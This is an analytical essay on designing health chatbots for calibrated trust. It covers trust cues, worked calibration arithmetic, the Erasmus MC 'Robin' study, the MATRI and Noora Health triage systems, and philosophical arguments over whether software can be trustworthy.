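Patients judge a chatbot by trust cues because they can't observe its accuracy. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) breaks this process into steps: the system has certain qualities, its makers display cues that may or may not reflect those qualities, and the user judges the system by those cues. Trust can fail to match the system's qualities because the cues misrepresent them or because the user misreads the cues, even when the system hasn't changed.

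People process cues either by examining the content carefully or by using a rule of thumb, such as "experts approve of it" or "machines don't make mistakes". They fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the content. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of about 2,500 web users, who mentioned the look of a site's design more often than anything else when judging whether to believe the site.

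To show what follows for design, they invent a symptom checker with two users: Jessie, a family doctor, and Eric, a patient who likes new technology but knows little about medicine or AI. Jessie can compare the app's diagnosis with her own, but Eric can't, so he may believe it because a computer produced it or because it agrees with what he already suspected. An explanation of the diagnosis also helps Jessie, but may simply impress Eric. He learns more from seeing how doctors rated the app's earlier diagnoses. But his trust comes partly from the sleek design and chat format, which have no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. The example is a way to analyse a design, but since it is invented, it isn't evidence about real patients.

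Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are truthful, reflect a real quality of the system, and lead the intended users to judge it accurately. But a dishonest company can copy most cues. To address this, Liao and Sundar borrow an idea from evolutionary psychology, that a signal is reliable if an animal or person of low quality lacks the resources to send it.

Many of the cues on a health chatbot fail this test. A developer can draw a white coat on an animated doctor just as easily whether its advice is good or bad. Fluent writing used to be a modest sign of education and effort, but a language model writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong. Liao and Sundar want the industry to favour cues that require real investment, such as audits, certification and endorsements from other people.

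However, a trust cue has to cost bad agents more than good ones, and expense alone doesn't guarantee that. In the symptom-checker example, explanations cost more to build than a simple accuracy figure, yet Liao and Sundar expect the explanations to mislead Eric more. They also treat a certificate from the company's own review board as a sound basis for his trust, but a company could cheaply appoint a lenient board. An outside audit that the chatbot might fail would give Eric much better evidence. Liao and Sundar do acknowledge that small companies with good products may be unable to afford the more expensive cues.

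### What is different about chatbots

Two papers from 2026 apply the theory to chatbots based on large language models. Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, argue that these products give people "strong cues to believe and weak means to check". Standard evaluations reward models more for guessing confidently than for admitting uncertainty, so wrong answers can sound as assured as right ones. People also trust medicines and aeroplanes they can't check themselves, but regulators and inspectors check those for them. With a chatbot, the signs of quality come from the same system that wrote the answer. Jaidka and Cai cite a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after acting on a chatbot's dietary suggestion.

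Showing sources has not solved the problem, because people rarely open them. In a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, participants clicked on a source in an AI-written summary in 1% of the visits where they saw one.

Jaidka and Cai think the remedy depends on whether the user is able to check an answer and whether she is motivated to. A tired nurse looking up her own symptoms could check but may not bother, and a short pause before the answer might be enough to get her to do it. An anxious parent may very much want to check but not know how, and needs a procedure to follow. Someone with neither the ability nor the motivation has little to judge the answer by except how well it reads.

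Jaidka and Cai would leave pauses and prompts off by default. The chatbot would add them only when the question is high-stakes and the user has been accepting answers without checking, and users could always skip them. They predict that extra obstacles would make things worse for people who already distrust chatbots. These people need easier ways to check answers, so that they can see for themselves when the answers are good. Jaidka and Cai state these proposals as eight predictions for others to test.

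Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, raises a more basic question about what trust is supposed to match. Earlier researchers imagined an operator using one tool for one purpose, such as a pilot, who can learn how reliable an autopilot is. But a general chatbot's reliability varies with the subject, the wording of the question and the version of the model, and Araujo asks whether one would have to assess every answer separately for every user. It is also unclear whether people trust the chatbot, the company that runs it or the sources it quotes.

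Testing a health chatbot on a single task, such as judging the urgency of headaches, gives patients a measure of performance to match their trust to. But that measure is an average, and a patient has to decide whether to trust a particular answer about their own headache.

### Three patients and 100 pieces of advice

Researchers often measure calibration in ways that hide misplaced trust. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method is to check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. But people who rank the two correctly could still trust both far too much. Jaidka and Cai propose subtracting the share of answers that are correct from the user's average confidence, so that zero means trust matches accuracy. They note that a user can score zero while being confident in the wrong answers and doubtful of the right ones.

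Counting how often patients follow advice is more informative, as long as correct and incorrect advice are counted separately. The two measures are the share of correct advice a patient follows and the share of incorrect advice she follows, called the over-reliance rate.

Suppose an agent gives each of three patients 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Patient A follows all of it. Patient B follows 60 of the right pieces and 4 of the wrong ones. Patient C follows 80% of each kind. In the last column, a mistake is either following wrong advice or refusing right advice.

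| Patient | Right advice followed | Over-reliance rate | All advice followed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 100% | 20 |
| B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64% | 24 |
| C | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 32 |

C makes the most mistakes, even though she looks perfect on average because she follows 80% of the agent's advice and the agent is right 80% of the time. By the same measure, A looks too trusting and B too suspicious. C would have done equally well by ignoring every fifth answer without reading it. A patient who followed all 20 wrong pieces of advice and only 60 of the 80 right ones would have done even worse, yet would also have followed exactly 80%.

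C lacks discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. One simple measure of discrimination is the share of right advice followed minus the over-reliance rate. The difference is 55 percentage points for B and zero for both A and C.

A nevertheless makes fewer mistakes than B, so the choice between them depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let refusing a right piece of advice cost 1 and following a wrong one cost k. Then the totals are:

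- Patient A: 20k
- Patient B: 20 + 4k
- Patient C: 16 + 16k

B does better than A when 20 + 4k is less than 20k, or when k is more than 1.25. If the two mistakes are equally bad, A does less harm, scoring 20 to B's 24. If following wrong advice is five times as bad as the other mistake, A scores 100 and B scores 40. In medicine k will often be well above 1.25, because missing an emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary trip to the doctor. For simple explanations k may be below 1.25, and then a patient loses more than she gains by being selective.

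C never does best at any value of k. She does worse than A when k is below 1.25 and worse than B when it is above. A patient who can't tell right advice from wrong at all should never try to match her reliance to the agent's accuracy. She should follow all of this agent's advice if k is below 4 and none of it if k is above 4, by the break-even rule in the previous section. Following 80% of it at random always gives a result between those two.

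Even B's judgement is not good enough for every task. If k is more than 15, she would do better to ignore the agent completely, for a loss of 80. For chest pain, k is 50 under the previous section's invented values, so her four errors alone would produce a loss of 200.

Patients can also discriminate by type of task, without assessing each answer. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time, but more often on some kinds of case than on others. A user who knows which kinds can still make good use of it. Suppose that 50 of the agent's 100 pieces of advice explain test results, and 48 of those are right, while the other 50 judge urgency, and only 32 are right. A patient who follows every explanation and ignores everything about urgency will follow 48 right pieces and 2 wrong ones. If k is 5 for both tasks, her weighted mistakes total 42, only slightly more than B's.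 This is the specificity that Lee and See wanted, and it is probably a more realistic hope for most patients than B's record.

### Who has to do the judging

The main objection to calibration is that it asks too much of patients. Patient B has to notice medical errors in 16 of the agent's 20 wrong answers to reject them, but she is asking a chatbot because she doesn't know the medicine. She may also be in pain or frightened. Jaidka and Cai themselves say that under pressure or strong emotion, even careful users judge an answer by its fluency and prefer reassurance to rigour.

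Calibrating patients' trust also does not improve the advice they get. A patient with perfectly calibrated trust in the chatbot that underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases would know to ignore it in an emergency. That is better than believing it, but if she has no doctor to call, she still has no reliable advice. A company could publish a low accuracy figure, see its users' trust fall to the same level, and report that they were well calibrated without improving the chatbot.

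Defenders of calibration can answer the first complaint by proposing that someone other than the patient do the work. Jaidka and Cai call miscalibration a design problem before it is a user problem. A hospital that knows its chatbot is good at explaining results and bad at judging urgency can restrict it to explaining results, so patients don't have to learn the difference. The agent can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Suppose it answers only 64 of the 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and sends the other 36 to a nurse. A patient who follows every answer will then follow as much right and wrong advice as B did, without having to judge which answers to trust, and the nurse can supply the 20 pieces of right advice that B rejected. The virtual nurse in Boston worked on this principle.

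This only works if the agent tends to be uncertain when it is wrong; otherwise it will hand over the wrong questions. Jaidka and Cai cite research in which large models learned to judge whether their own answers were correct, so the approach is plausible, but a hospital would have to test it on its own patients' questions. Someone must also want to pay for it, and pauses and referrals reduce the engagement that consumer companies try to maximise. Jaidka and Cai therefore look to regulators and to institutional buyers like health services, which bear some of the cost when patients get things wrong.

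The second complaint is correct, and defenders of calibration can accept it. Matching trust to what an agent can do helps people use it well, but doesn't excuse its faults. However good an agent becomes, it will sometimes be wrong, so someone still has to decide which of its answers to act on.

However, the harm depends heavily on the agent's quality. With k at 5, the harm from Patient A's mistakes totals 100. It would fall to 40 if she learned to tell right advice from wrong as well as B does, and to 25 if the agent improved from 80% right to 95% while she went on following everything without a thought.

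## The case for designing for trustworthiness, even if trust falls

Some designers want to focus on improving the agent and stop treating patients' trust as a goal, because a better agent protects even patients who follow everything it says. They accept that patients may trust an agent less once it refuses to answer some questions or tells them that it works from a script.

### Persuasion works for bad agents too

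When online shopping began in the late 1990s, many people were afraid to pay through a website, and researchers wrote guidelines on how to make a site look trustworthy. Phishing scammers, who imitate real companies to steal passwords, now follow the same guidelines, as Sasse observed in *Ignore These At Your Peril* (2010). The guidelines help a scammer as much as an honest shop because they concern only how the site looks.

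A chatbot's warm tone has the same weakness. If it makes a patient more willing to follow advice, it does so whether the advice is right or wrong. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) compares chatbots to skilled salespeople, who can win a customer's trust without acting in the customer's interest.

People may keep following a bad agent even after they notice its faults. *Trustworthy Embodied Conversational Agents for Healthcare* (Lupetti, Hagens et al., 2023) cites studies of robots that suggest this. In one, a robot moved erratically and got people's preferences wrong. People thought it less reliable but were just as willing to follow its instructions, even unusual ones. In another, people relied on a robot's guidance during an emergency evacuation even when it performed poorly.

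Patients often don't notice an agent's faults because they rarely know its limits. In the tests at Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health recognised strokes but missed many less obvious emergencies, so a careful patient who tried it out with stroke symptoms would have been reassured. It was also supposed to show a crisis line to anyone who described thoughts of self-harm, but Medical Economics reports that this banner appeared inconsistently, so a patient who saw it once could not rely on seeing it again.

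If patients can't tell where an agent is weak, a more persuasive design leads them to follow more of its wrong advice. Whether the design does more harm than good depends on how often the agent is right, which designers don't know unless they have tested it. *Design for Trusted and Trustworthy Services* (2014) calls on interface researchers to help engineers build trustworthy systems, and warns that working on users' perceptions alone could manipulate them into trusting systems that don't deserve it.

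By this argument, a designer should first make the agent fit for its task and tell patients plainly what it can't do, and only then think about making it appealing. The argument doesn't show that small talk was wrong for Boston's virtual nurse, since doctors had already reviewed the information it gave.

### Robin and the referencing style

Lupetti and her colleagues tried to apply this reasoning at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. One of its clinics advises women on diet and lifestyle before and during pregnancy. Nurses there ask every patient the same questions and process the answers by hand. *Trustworthy voice assistants for healthcare* (Hagens, 2022), a master's thesis on the same project as Lupetti's later paper, reports that the nurses said this work felt robotic. The team wanted an agent to take over the questionnaires and routine check-ins and leave the rest to the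 nurses.

The researchers first tried a Google Nest smart speaker, but it raised worries about privacy and about what a large company would do with the data. A moving pattern of colours seemed too abstract, and a photorealistic face made with deepfake software looked ghostly. They settled on Robin, a cartoon woman in a white coat like the ones the clinic's staff wear. For comparison, they made a text chatbot and placed it on an image of the clinic's website.

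Robin and the chatbot each came in two versions. One used a referencing style, in which the agent attributes its advice to named professionals or institutions. It would tell a patient that, according to a particular expert at the hospital, she should eat 300 grams of vegetables a day. The other would just tell her to eat 300 grams. The idea for the referencing style came from Kowatsch's chatbots for children with chronic illnesses, which introduced themselves as a health professional's assistant.

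A researcher in the next room controlled both agents, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study. She typed the chatbot's messages and spoke Robin's lines, while an animation program copied her head movements and facial expressions onto the cartoon. The team told participants that they would be using an experimental conversational system, and revealed the researcher's role only afterwards. The researcher followed a script prepared with a nurse from the clinic. If someone asked an unexpected question that needed clinical knowledge, she told them to contact a nurse or an obstetrician.

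The participants were 18 women in the clinic's programme and seven male partners who had come with them. Twelve people were in sessions with Robin, six for each style, and the other 13 were in sessions with the chatbot. Each session lasted about five minutes, and a researcher then interviewed the participants. She took notes instead of recording the interviews, and the team sorted the answers under five assumptions it had made in advance.

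| What the team assumed | What participants said |
|---|---|
| People would prefer talking to Robin over typing to the chatbot | Comments on both were mixed |
| People would see that the agent replaced only routine work | Many feared losing contact with a nurse |
| The hospital's reputation would reassure people about privacy | Few raised the subject |
| Robin's coat and cartoon appearance would convey competence | Most were indifferent to them |
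| The referencing style would make the agent seem competent | Robin seemed less competent with it |

The coat had very little effect. Hagens reports that Robin's appearance helped to complete the picture for two of 12 people. One of the others said that different clothes would have made no difference, and some had paid no attention to how Robin looked. The sample is small, but the result is a useful warning to anyone who expects a uniform to matter much in a real clinic.

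The result for the referencing style surprised the team more. Five of the six people who met Robin without references were mostly positive, and found it credible or could imagine using it in future. Only one of the six who met Robin with references was mostly positive. According to the paper, the other five were uneasy, though it identifies only four of them. One felt that she was talking to an automated system that could give only standard answers, and another felt that it failed as soon as the conversation left the script.

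### Is less trust an encouraging result?

Lupetti and colleagues call these results encouraging. They argue that complete trust in such an agent would be a danger sign, and that patients should know when to trust it and when not to. Participants seemed to make this distinction, since they would accept the agent for routine questions but wanted a nurse if there was a problem. The references also accurately showed that the agent's knowledge came from the hospital's experts, which a more confident manner would not have done. Lupetti and colleagues therefore suggest that a referencing style could discourage patients from relying on an agent too much.

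This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study gives it little support. The two versions of Robin differed in much more than references. The referencing version was neutral and factual, made no small talk and worked through standard questions. In one sample line, Robin told the patient that they would move on because time was limited. The other version was caring and personal, followed up on the patient's answers, and might ask how a problem affected the patient's sleep. People who complained of standard answers may have been objecting to the script, and nobody blamed the references. Hagens adds that the researcher found it hard to work the references into her lines, which caused unnatural pauses.

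The sample is also small. If the style had made no difference and six of the 12 people would have liked Robin anyway, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still happen by chance about 8% of the time.

In her thesis, Hagens reached the opposite conclusion about the same sessions. She reports that people considered Robin "more of an expert" with references than without, and she advises designers to use them, though not so many that the agent sounds like a know-it-all. The two accounts also seem to place similar remarks under different versions. In the thesis, someone who heard the references called the coat a finishing touch, but in the paper, the person who said that the coat completed the picture had heard none. The complaint that Robin felt automated and couldn't handle anything difficult appears under the confident version in the thesis and under the referencing version in the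 paper. The labels may be mixed up in one of the analyses, or the authors may have changed their minds about what people meant. Hagens is an author of both, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, the study can't establish even the direction of the effect.

Even if the paper is right that references lowered trust, they wouldn't explain why patients distinguished between routine and serious matters. The authors report that people compared Robin unfavourably with a nurse whichever style they had heard. Patients may already have believed, sensibly, that a cartoon shouldn't handle an emergency.

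The authors' theory also allowed them to welcome either result. They had expected references to raise trust by lending Robin the hospital's authority, and to lower it by revealing its limits. Whether a fall in trust is good depends on whether the advice deserved trust. A nurse had helped write the script for Robin's advice, so the advice was presumably sound, and patients who doubted it on diet and sleep were probably trusting it too little.

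The Erasmus team never measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and it gave them no wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports such a test, in which community health workers followed 90.5% of a chatbot's correct answers and only 9.1% of its incorrect ones when it wrote in the formal style of a health department. This is the kind of result the Erasmus team hoped for, though it comes from health workers and not from patients.

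Finally, the team left accurate dialogue, risk monitoring and proper data handling out of the study because these need technical work, but they are most of what makes an agent trustworthy. The study tested how trustworthy an agent seemed to people in a five-minute conversation. The interview that followed could last no more than a minute or two, according to Hagens. A nurse had welcomed participants beforehand and sometimes joked about Robin, and patients wondered why they needed the agent when the nurse was available.

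The case for designing for trustworthiness doesn't depend on the referencing style, so none of this refutes it. But the evidence for that case has to come from systems whose makers built and tested the parts the Erasmus team left out.

### What the designer has to build

Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, compiled requirements from 43 earlier studies. Many of the requirements concern what a chatbot does. It should recognise talk of suicide and direct the person to emergency help. In unfamiliar situations, it should refer the user to a professional and avoid making things up. Its makers should keep conversations confidential, publish its accuracy and known weaknesses, and explain which situations it can handle.

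The same checklist asks for a human-like tone, pauses that imitate natural conversation, and rapport that grows over time. These features may make a chatbot more pleasant, and in mental health care a good relationship may itself help the patient, but a chatbot could have all of them and still miss a suicide threat. The checklist puts accurate information next to the human-like tone under the heading "Build Trust", so a developer who reports only the number of items met could offset a failure on accuracy with a success on tone.

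Haran and colleagues applied the checklist to Woebot, a widely used mental health chatbot, and found that it did well on transparency but that its makers had buried important information in the website. The makers described accuracy testing but published no figures, and they mentioned yearly outside privacy assessments without making clear who carried them out. Haran and colleagues accept that some items need a scale instead of a yes or no, and they write that meeting every requirement would not be enough to justify a chatbot's existence. The checklist is most useful for deciding what to build and test.

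#### Recognising emergencies

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed this way, which answers pregnant women's questions on WhatsApp in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. Before a language model writes anything, the software works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a mother who has given birth or a newborn. It then searches for phrases that signal danger, such as heavy bleeding, and ignores them if a word like "no" or "without" comes shortly before. If it finds none, it measures how close the message is in meaning to 22 descriptions of emergencies. If the match is close, it sends a message written in advance by experts that tells the woman to get care at once. If the match is weaker, it tells her to get care the same day.

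The team tested MATRI on 150 invented patients, each with a message in all three languages. MATRI escalated 239 (88.5%) of the 270 messages that called for care, and raised false alarms on 24 of the 180 that did not. It caught 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of cases that needed care the same day.

Most of the escalations, 160 out of 263, came from a second check that the software runs after the language model has drafted an answer. The first check alone would have missed them. Making either check more sensitive would catch more emergencies but also send more healthy women to hospital, so clinicians have to help decide how sensitive each check should be.

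#### Declining and handing over

MATRI does not diagnose, prescribe or recommend individual treatments. It gave a prewritten response to 17 of 781 real questions. Experts reviewed those 17 decisions and agreed with 15. In the other two cases, it had refused to answer when it could have helped.

*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) goes further with CASELy, an agent for social and emotional learning that asks Socratic questions and gives no advice, so that the decision stays with the user. This prevents bad advice, but it also means the agent can't tell a woman who is bleeding to go to hospital. In health care, declining to answer is safe only if the patient learns where else to turn and somebody is there when she does. The Erasmus script sent unexpected clinical questions to a nurse or an obstetrician, which was easy to promise in a hospital. A company whose chatbot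 serves a whole country can tell people to see a doctor without having one to offer them.

Refusals also make an agent look less impressive. Jha and colleagues used another AI model to grade answers to the 781 real questions, and at first it marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. They had to give it the source passages and tell it to check claims against them. Patients who see only the answer may well make the same mistake, which is one way a more trustworthy agent could lose trust.

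#### Vetted sources

For questions that pass the first safety check, MATRI searches a collection of guidelines chosen for pregnancy care in India. The language model must base its answer on the passages the search finds. This doesn't guarantee a good answer, because the search might miss a passage containing the warning sign that makes a symptom urgent. In a test with 100 questions, the first ten results included at least one useful passage 88% of the time, but on average they contained only 43% of the useful passages.

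The AI grader scored answers to the real questions from 1 (best) to 3, and the results support the same conclusion. Answers based on the guidelines scored 1.57 for correctness, slightly worse than the 1.52 for answers written without them. Using the safety checks as well as the guidelines improved the score to 1.39. The model without guidelines or safety checks gave the most complete answers, so the safer system told patients somewhat less. The grader agreed only moderately with human experts about correctness, so small differences between these scores mean little.

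#### Data protection

The Erasmus team assumed that the hospital's good name would reassure patients about privacy, and few participants raised the subject. Yet the study's setup let the researcher overhear couples discussing what to tell the chatbot when they didn't know anyone was listening. Hagens recognised this as a violation of their privacy and left those conversations out of her results. Her decision, rather than their trust in the hospital, protected the patients. In a working product, the designers would have to make sure that the microphone was off.

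Data protection can also make testing harder. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had agreements with the government that forbade sending patients' data to outside companies, so their own busy clinicians had to label the test messages. That limited them to 769 messages.

#### Audit

Jagga and colleagues work at Noora Health, a non-profit whose staff answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly from new and expectant mothers and their families. Software flags likely emergencies for the nurses, and patients never deal with it directly. At first, a single language model checked each message against a list of danger signs. When it made a mistake, staff could look for the cause only by reading its reasoning, one message at a time. After every change to its instructions, they had to retest the whole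 system in case something else had broken.

In the new version, the language model only identifies symptoms, from a list of 184, and facts such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules written by clinicians, initially 231, then determine whether the message is an emergency. When the software failed to flag a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 as an emergency, the team could see that it had correctly identified severe hypertension, but that the rule applied only to women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians then widened the rule. They have added 48 rules since June 2026 without changing the language model.

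In a test on 427 of the messages, the share of emergencies that the software caught rose from 56.5% to 81.0%. Most of the gain came from the rules, since a single language model given the same rules caught 83.7%, which is not a meaningful difference. Dividing the work made mistakes easier to find and fix but did not make the system measurably more accurate.

The new version still missed about one emergency in five, which would be alarming if nobody else read the messages. Some of the misses may be matters of opinion, since the two clinicians who independently labelled the messages agreed on only 83% of them. Noora has not yet measured whether the software improves patients' health.

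How outsiders can prove that an agent meets such requirements is a separate problem from building it.

### Sorting the features of a pregnancy agent

A designer can sort an agent's features by whether the patient can notice them and whether they improve the advice she gets or what happens to her next. The table does this for an imaginary agent for pregnant women.

| Feature | Can she notice it? | Does it improve her care? | What it can change |
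|---|---|---|---|
| A white hospital coat | Yes | No | Trust only |
| Pauses that imitate a person typing | Yes | No | Trust only |
| "Your midwife recommends this", when no midwife has seen the advice | Yes | No | Trust only |
| Emergency detection that runs unseen | No | Yes, if it works | Trustworthiness only |
| A log that lets clinicians trace and correct errors | No | Yes, if they use it | Trustworthiness only |
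| Automatic deletion of old conversations, unannounced | No | Yes, it protects her privacy | Trustworthiness only |
| Advice taken from a real guideline, with a link to it | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A nurse who takes over worrying questions and replies | Yes | Yes | Both |

Suppose a woman 34 weeks pregnant writes that her baby has hardly moved since the morning. The coat and the pauses may affect whether she believes the reply, but not its content. The software's emergency detection, which she cannot see, may determine whether she goes to hospital. Noora's rules treat reduced movement as an emergency in the second and third trimesters, but not in the first, so the software must also identify the stage of pregnancy correctly. If the designers compared versions of the agent using a trust questionnaire after an ordinary conversation, the coat might raise the score, but the detection would not.

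The referencing style can fall into more than one row. A reference to a midwife who never saw the advice suggests authority the advice doesn't have, as a white coat does, but in a more specific way. If the hospital's guideline determines the advice, and the patient can open it and find the relevant sentence, the reference gives her accurate information about the agent's quality and is close to what Liao and Sundar call a warranted cue. Few people click on such links, but a clinician who audits the agent can, and the link makes an invented recommendation easier to catch. Robin's references fell in between, because they were presumably true but a patient in a five-minute conversation had no way to check them.

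Some features that improve an agent may also reduce patients' trust in it, such as refusing a request or stating plainly that it can't judge chest pain. A designer who counts trust as a benefit in itself will be tempted to remove these features.

### If nobody trusts it

One objection is that a trustworthy agent can't help patients if none of them trust it. The strength of this objection depends on how good the more appealing agent would have been.

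Suppose that 1,000 patients each follow one piece of advice from a friendly chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If right advice does 1 unit of good and wrong advice does 5 units of harm, as in the earlier example, the chatbot does 800 units of good and 1,000 of harm, for a net harm of 200. A more careful agent is right 95% of the time but puts off most patients, so only 300 follow its advice. It does 285 units of good and 75 of harm, for a net benefit of 210, so patients as a group are better off with the careful agent even though 700 fewer of them follow its advice.

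But if the friendly chatbot is right 90% of the time, its 1,000 followers have a net benefit of 400. The careful agent would now need at least 572 followers to do as much good. With 300, it does less good overall, even though each follower is better off. The objection therefore fails when the alternative is a harmful agent, but it is strong when the choice is between a good agent and a slightly better one that far fewer people will use.

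Lupetti and colleagues reply that under-reliance would do little harm in their clinic, because patients would use the agent for 15 to 30 minutes at a time, no more than once every two weeks. That is fair for a clinic with nurses nearby, but under-reliance could harm a woman who has no nurse and disbelieves a correct instruction to go to hospital.

However, careful design need not drive people away. Jha and colleagues randomly assigned about 30,000 people on an Indian health platform to either a version of MATRI or the older question-answering system. Over two weeks, those assigned to MATRI sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person, including more about specific symptoms. Similar shares of the two groups sent at least one such message (21.4% with MATRI and 20.2% with the older system), but those who did sent more of them to MATRI.

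This shows that an agent with safety checks, restricted sources and refusals can attract more use than a simpler one. But those features may not be what attracted people, since MATRI also had a modern language model, which can answer more flexibly. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare MATRI with the same language model without the safeguards. People may also send messages without trusting the answers, and the pilot has no results on health.

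Designers can also try to increase trust while keeping to the principle, by choosing features from the "both" rows of the table. *Design for Trusted and Trustworthy Services* recommends reliable signals of this kind, along with economic incentives for companies to behave well. Its review of online security found that the signals companies offered were not accurate enough and demanded too much effort from users. A link to the one sentence that the advice depends on would be better than a link to a 90-page guideline, which would also demand too much effort.

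Some safeguards help even patients who don't trust the software at all. A woman who texts Noora about heavy bleeding can benefit from its emergency detection even if she would never let a computer judge her pregnancy. The software only flags her message and a nurse answers it, so the nurse is the one she has to trust.

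## The case for trusting only the people behind the agent

Noora's patients need to trust a nurse but don't need to trust the software, and some philosophers think the same applies to all medical AI. In their view, software can be reliable, but only people can be trustworthy, so a patient who says she trusts a chatbot is either confused or means that she trusts the people who made it.

If patients should trust only the people behind an agent, designers should make the agent reliable, tell patients who is responsible for it, and avoid making it sound like someone who cares about them. They shouldn't try to raise or calibrate patients' trust in the agent itself.

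### Why reliability may not be enough

Hatherley begins *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and his plan relies on her doing it again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to Dr Smith, his GP of 15 years, confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan seems to trust the person he relies on.

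Hatherley takes two explanations of the difference from the philosophy of trust. The first is that trust responds to motives. Annette Baier held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us, not just on their habits or fear. For Russell Hardin, trusting someone requires believing that the person takes our interests into account because they are ours. He wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests. Jane doesn't know that Stan exists, so she has no motives towards him, and an AI system has no motives towards anybody.

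The other explanation is that relying on someone means predicting that she will do something, while trusting her means judging that she ought to do it. Brendan's trust puts Dr Smith under an obligation, and he can blame her if she ignores it. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, blaming the system makes no sense, and people would instead blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital.

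On either explanation, an AI system can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise. In his terms, what designers call a chatbot's trustworthiness is only reliability, and he thinks the European Union's "trustworthy AI" project should be about "reliable AI" instead.

Hatherley also predicts that if AI comes to diagnose better than doctors do, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, as they would to a better-informed expert. Patients will then depend on the software's judgement instead of the doctor's. A stethoscope never had this effect, because the doctor interprets what she hears through it. Since patients can't trust the software in the full sense, Hatherley expects medicine to lose some of the trust that makes them willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

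This prediction assumes that the patient has a doctor like Dr Smith. KFF's polling showed that many people who ask chatbots about their health don't, so their reliance on software doesn't replace a trusting relationship. A doctor also doesn't have to become less trustworthy when she defers to a better source. Brendan can trust Dr Smith to know when to follow a program that reads scans, just as he trusts her to know when to send him to a specialist. Hatherley also leaves out trust in institutions, although a hospital can take responsibility for the software it uses.

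### Two defences of trusting software

The philosophers Ferrario, Loi and Viganò replied that Hatherley assumes trust is a relation between humans. They define trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control of the elements that make it trustworthy. By this definition, a patient who relies on her chatbot but checks every source it gives doesn't trust it much. If she stops checking, she trusts it, even if she doesn't think it wishes her well.

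This is practical because researchers can observe how much people check. But it applies better to a doctor who chooses not to check than to a patient, who has no access to the chatbot's training or test results. She would seem to count as trusting the chatbot even if she used it reluctantly, for lack of anything better. And if Stan stopped watching the house and just assumed that Jane would leave, he would apparently count as trusting her, which Hatherley's example was meant to rule out.

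Starke and colleagues, in *Intentional machines* (2022), accept that intentions matter to trust but argue that AI systems contain "technically mediated intentions". For example, a company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking builds that aim into the product, and it will keep shaping the answers after the designers stop working on it. Starke and colleagues therefore suggest assessing a system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence.

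A sceptic can argue that any intentions behind a conversational agent belong to its designers. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* follows the ethicist Julian Savulescu and his colleagues in treating talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design and use it. On this view, patients must trust programmers they will almost certainly never meet. Those programmers' priorities influence the treatment, which brings back some of medicine's old paternalism.

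The two sides disagree about what the word "trust" applies to, but they would tell a patient to look at much the same evidence: what the company built the chatbot to do, how the company makes money from it, and who has checked it.

### Being counted on

Hatherley draws on an early paper by the philosopher Karen Jones, which describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones no longer treats goodwill as a separate requirement. A person is trustworthy towards someone in some area if she is competent in it and would treat the other person's reliance on her as a compelling reason to act. Stronger reasons can outweigh a compelling one, but not easily. By this standard, a bad-tempered doctor who dislikes her patient can still be trustworthy, because conscientiousness can make her respond to his dependence just as affection could.

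Acting from fear or self-interest doesn't make someone trustworthy. Someone who helps only to avoid punishment is responding to the threat, and would stop if it disappeared. Jones takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an officer lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies they ever had an arrangement. He had cooperated while it served his interests, but the officer's dependence on him had never mattered to him.

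A company that corrects its chatbot's mistakes only because it would otherwise lose subscribers is in Trifonov's position. It will be reliable as long as patients notice the mistakes, but they often can't.

Chatbots are a harder case than the diagnostic systems Hatherley had in mind. A language model may well answer differently when a patient says she is alone and depending on it, so its behaviour can resemble the responsiveness that Jones describes. But the patient can't tell from the conversation whether anything inside the model amounts to treating her dependence as a reason.

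Jones also describes "rich" trustworthiness, which people have when they reliably show others what they can and can't be counted on for. They have to know the limits of their own competence, which certification boards and watchdogs can help them recognize. Designers can build an agent to show users its limits even if Hatherley is right about motives. MATRI, the Indian pregnancy chatbot, declines to diagnose and directs women with danger signs to care, and those limits are useful whether or not software can be trustworthy.

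### A chatbot that says "I care"

Suppose a health chatbot writes, "I care about how you're feeling." On Hatherley's view, this is false no matter who built the chatbot, and it invites the patient to rely on goodwill that doesn't exist. For Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, the sentence should be irrelevant because it doesn't make the agent more suitable to rely on. On Starke and colleagues' reasoning, it might be roughly true if the makers designed the chatbot for the patient's benefit, and misleading if they designed it to sell her a subscription.

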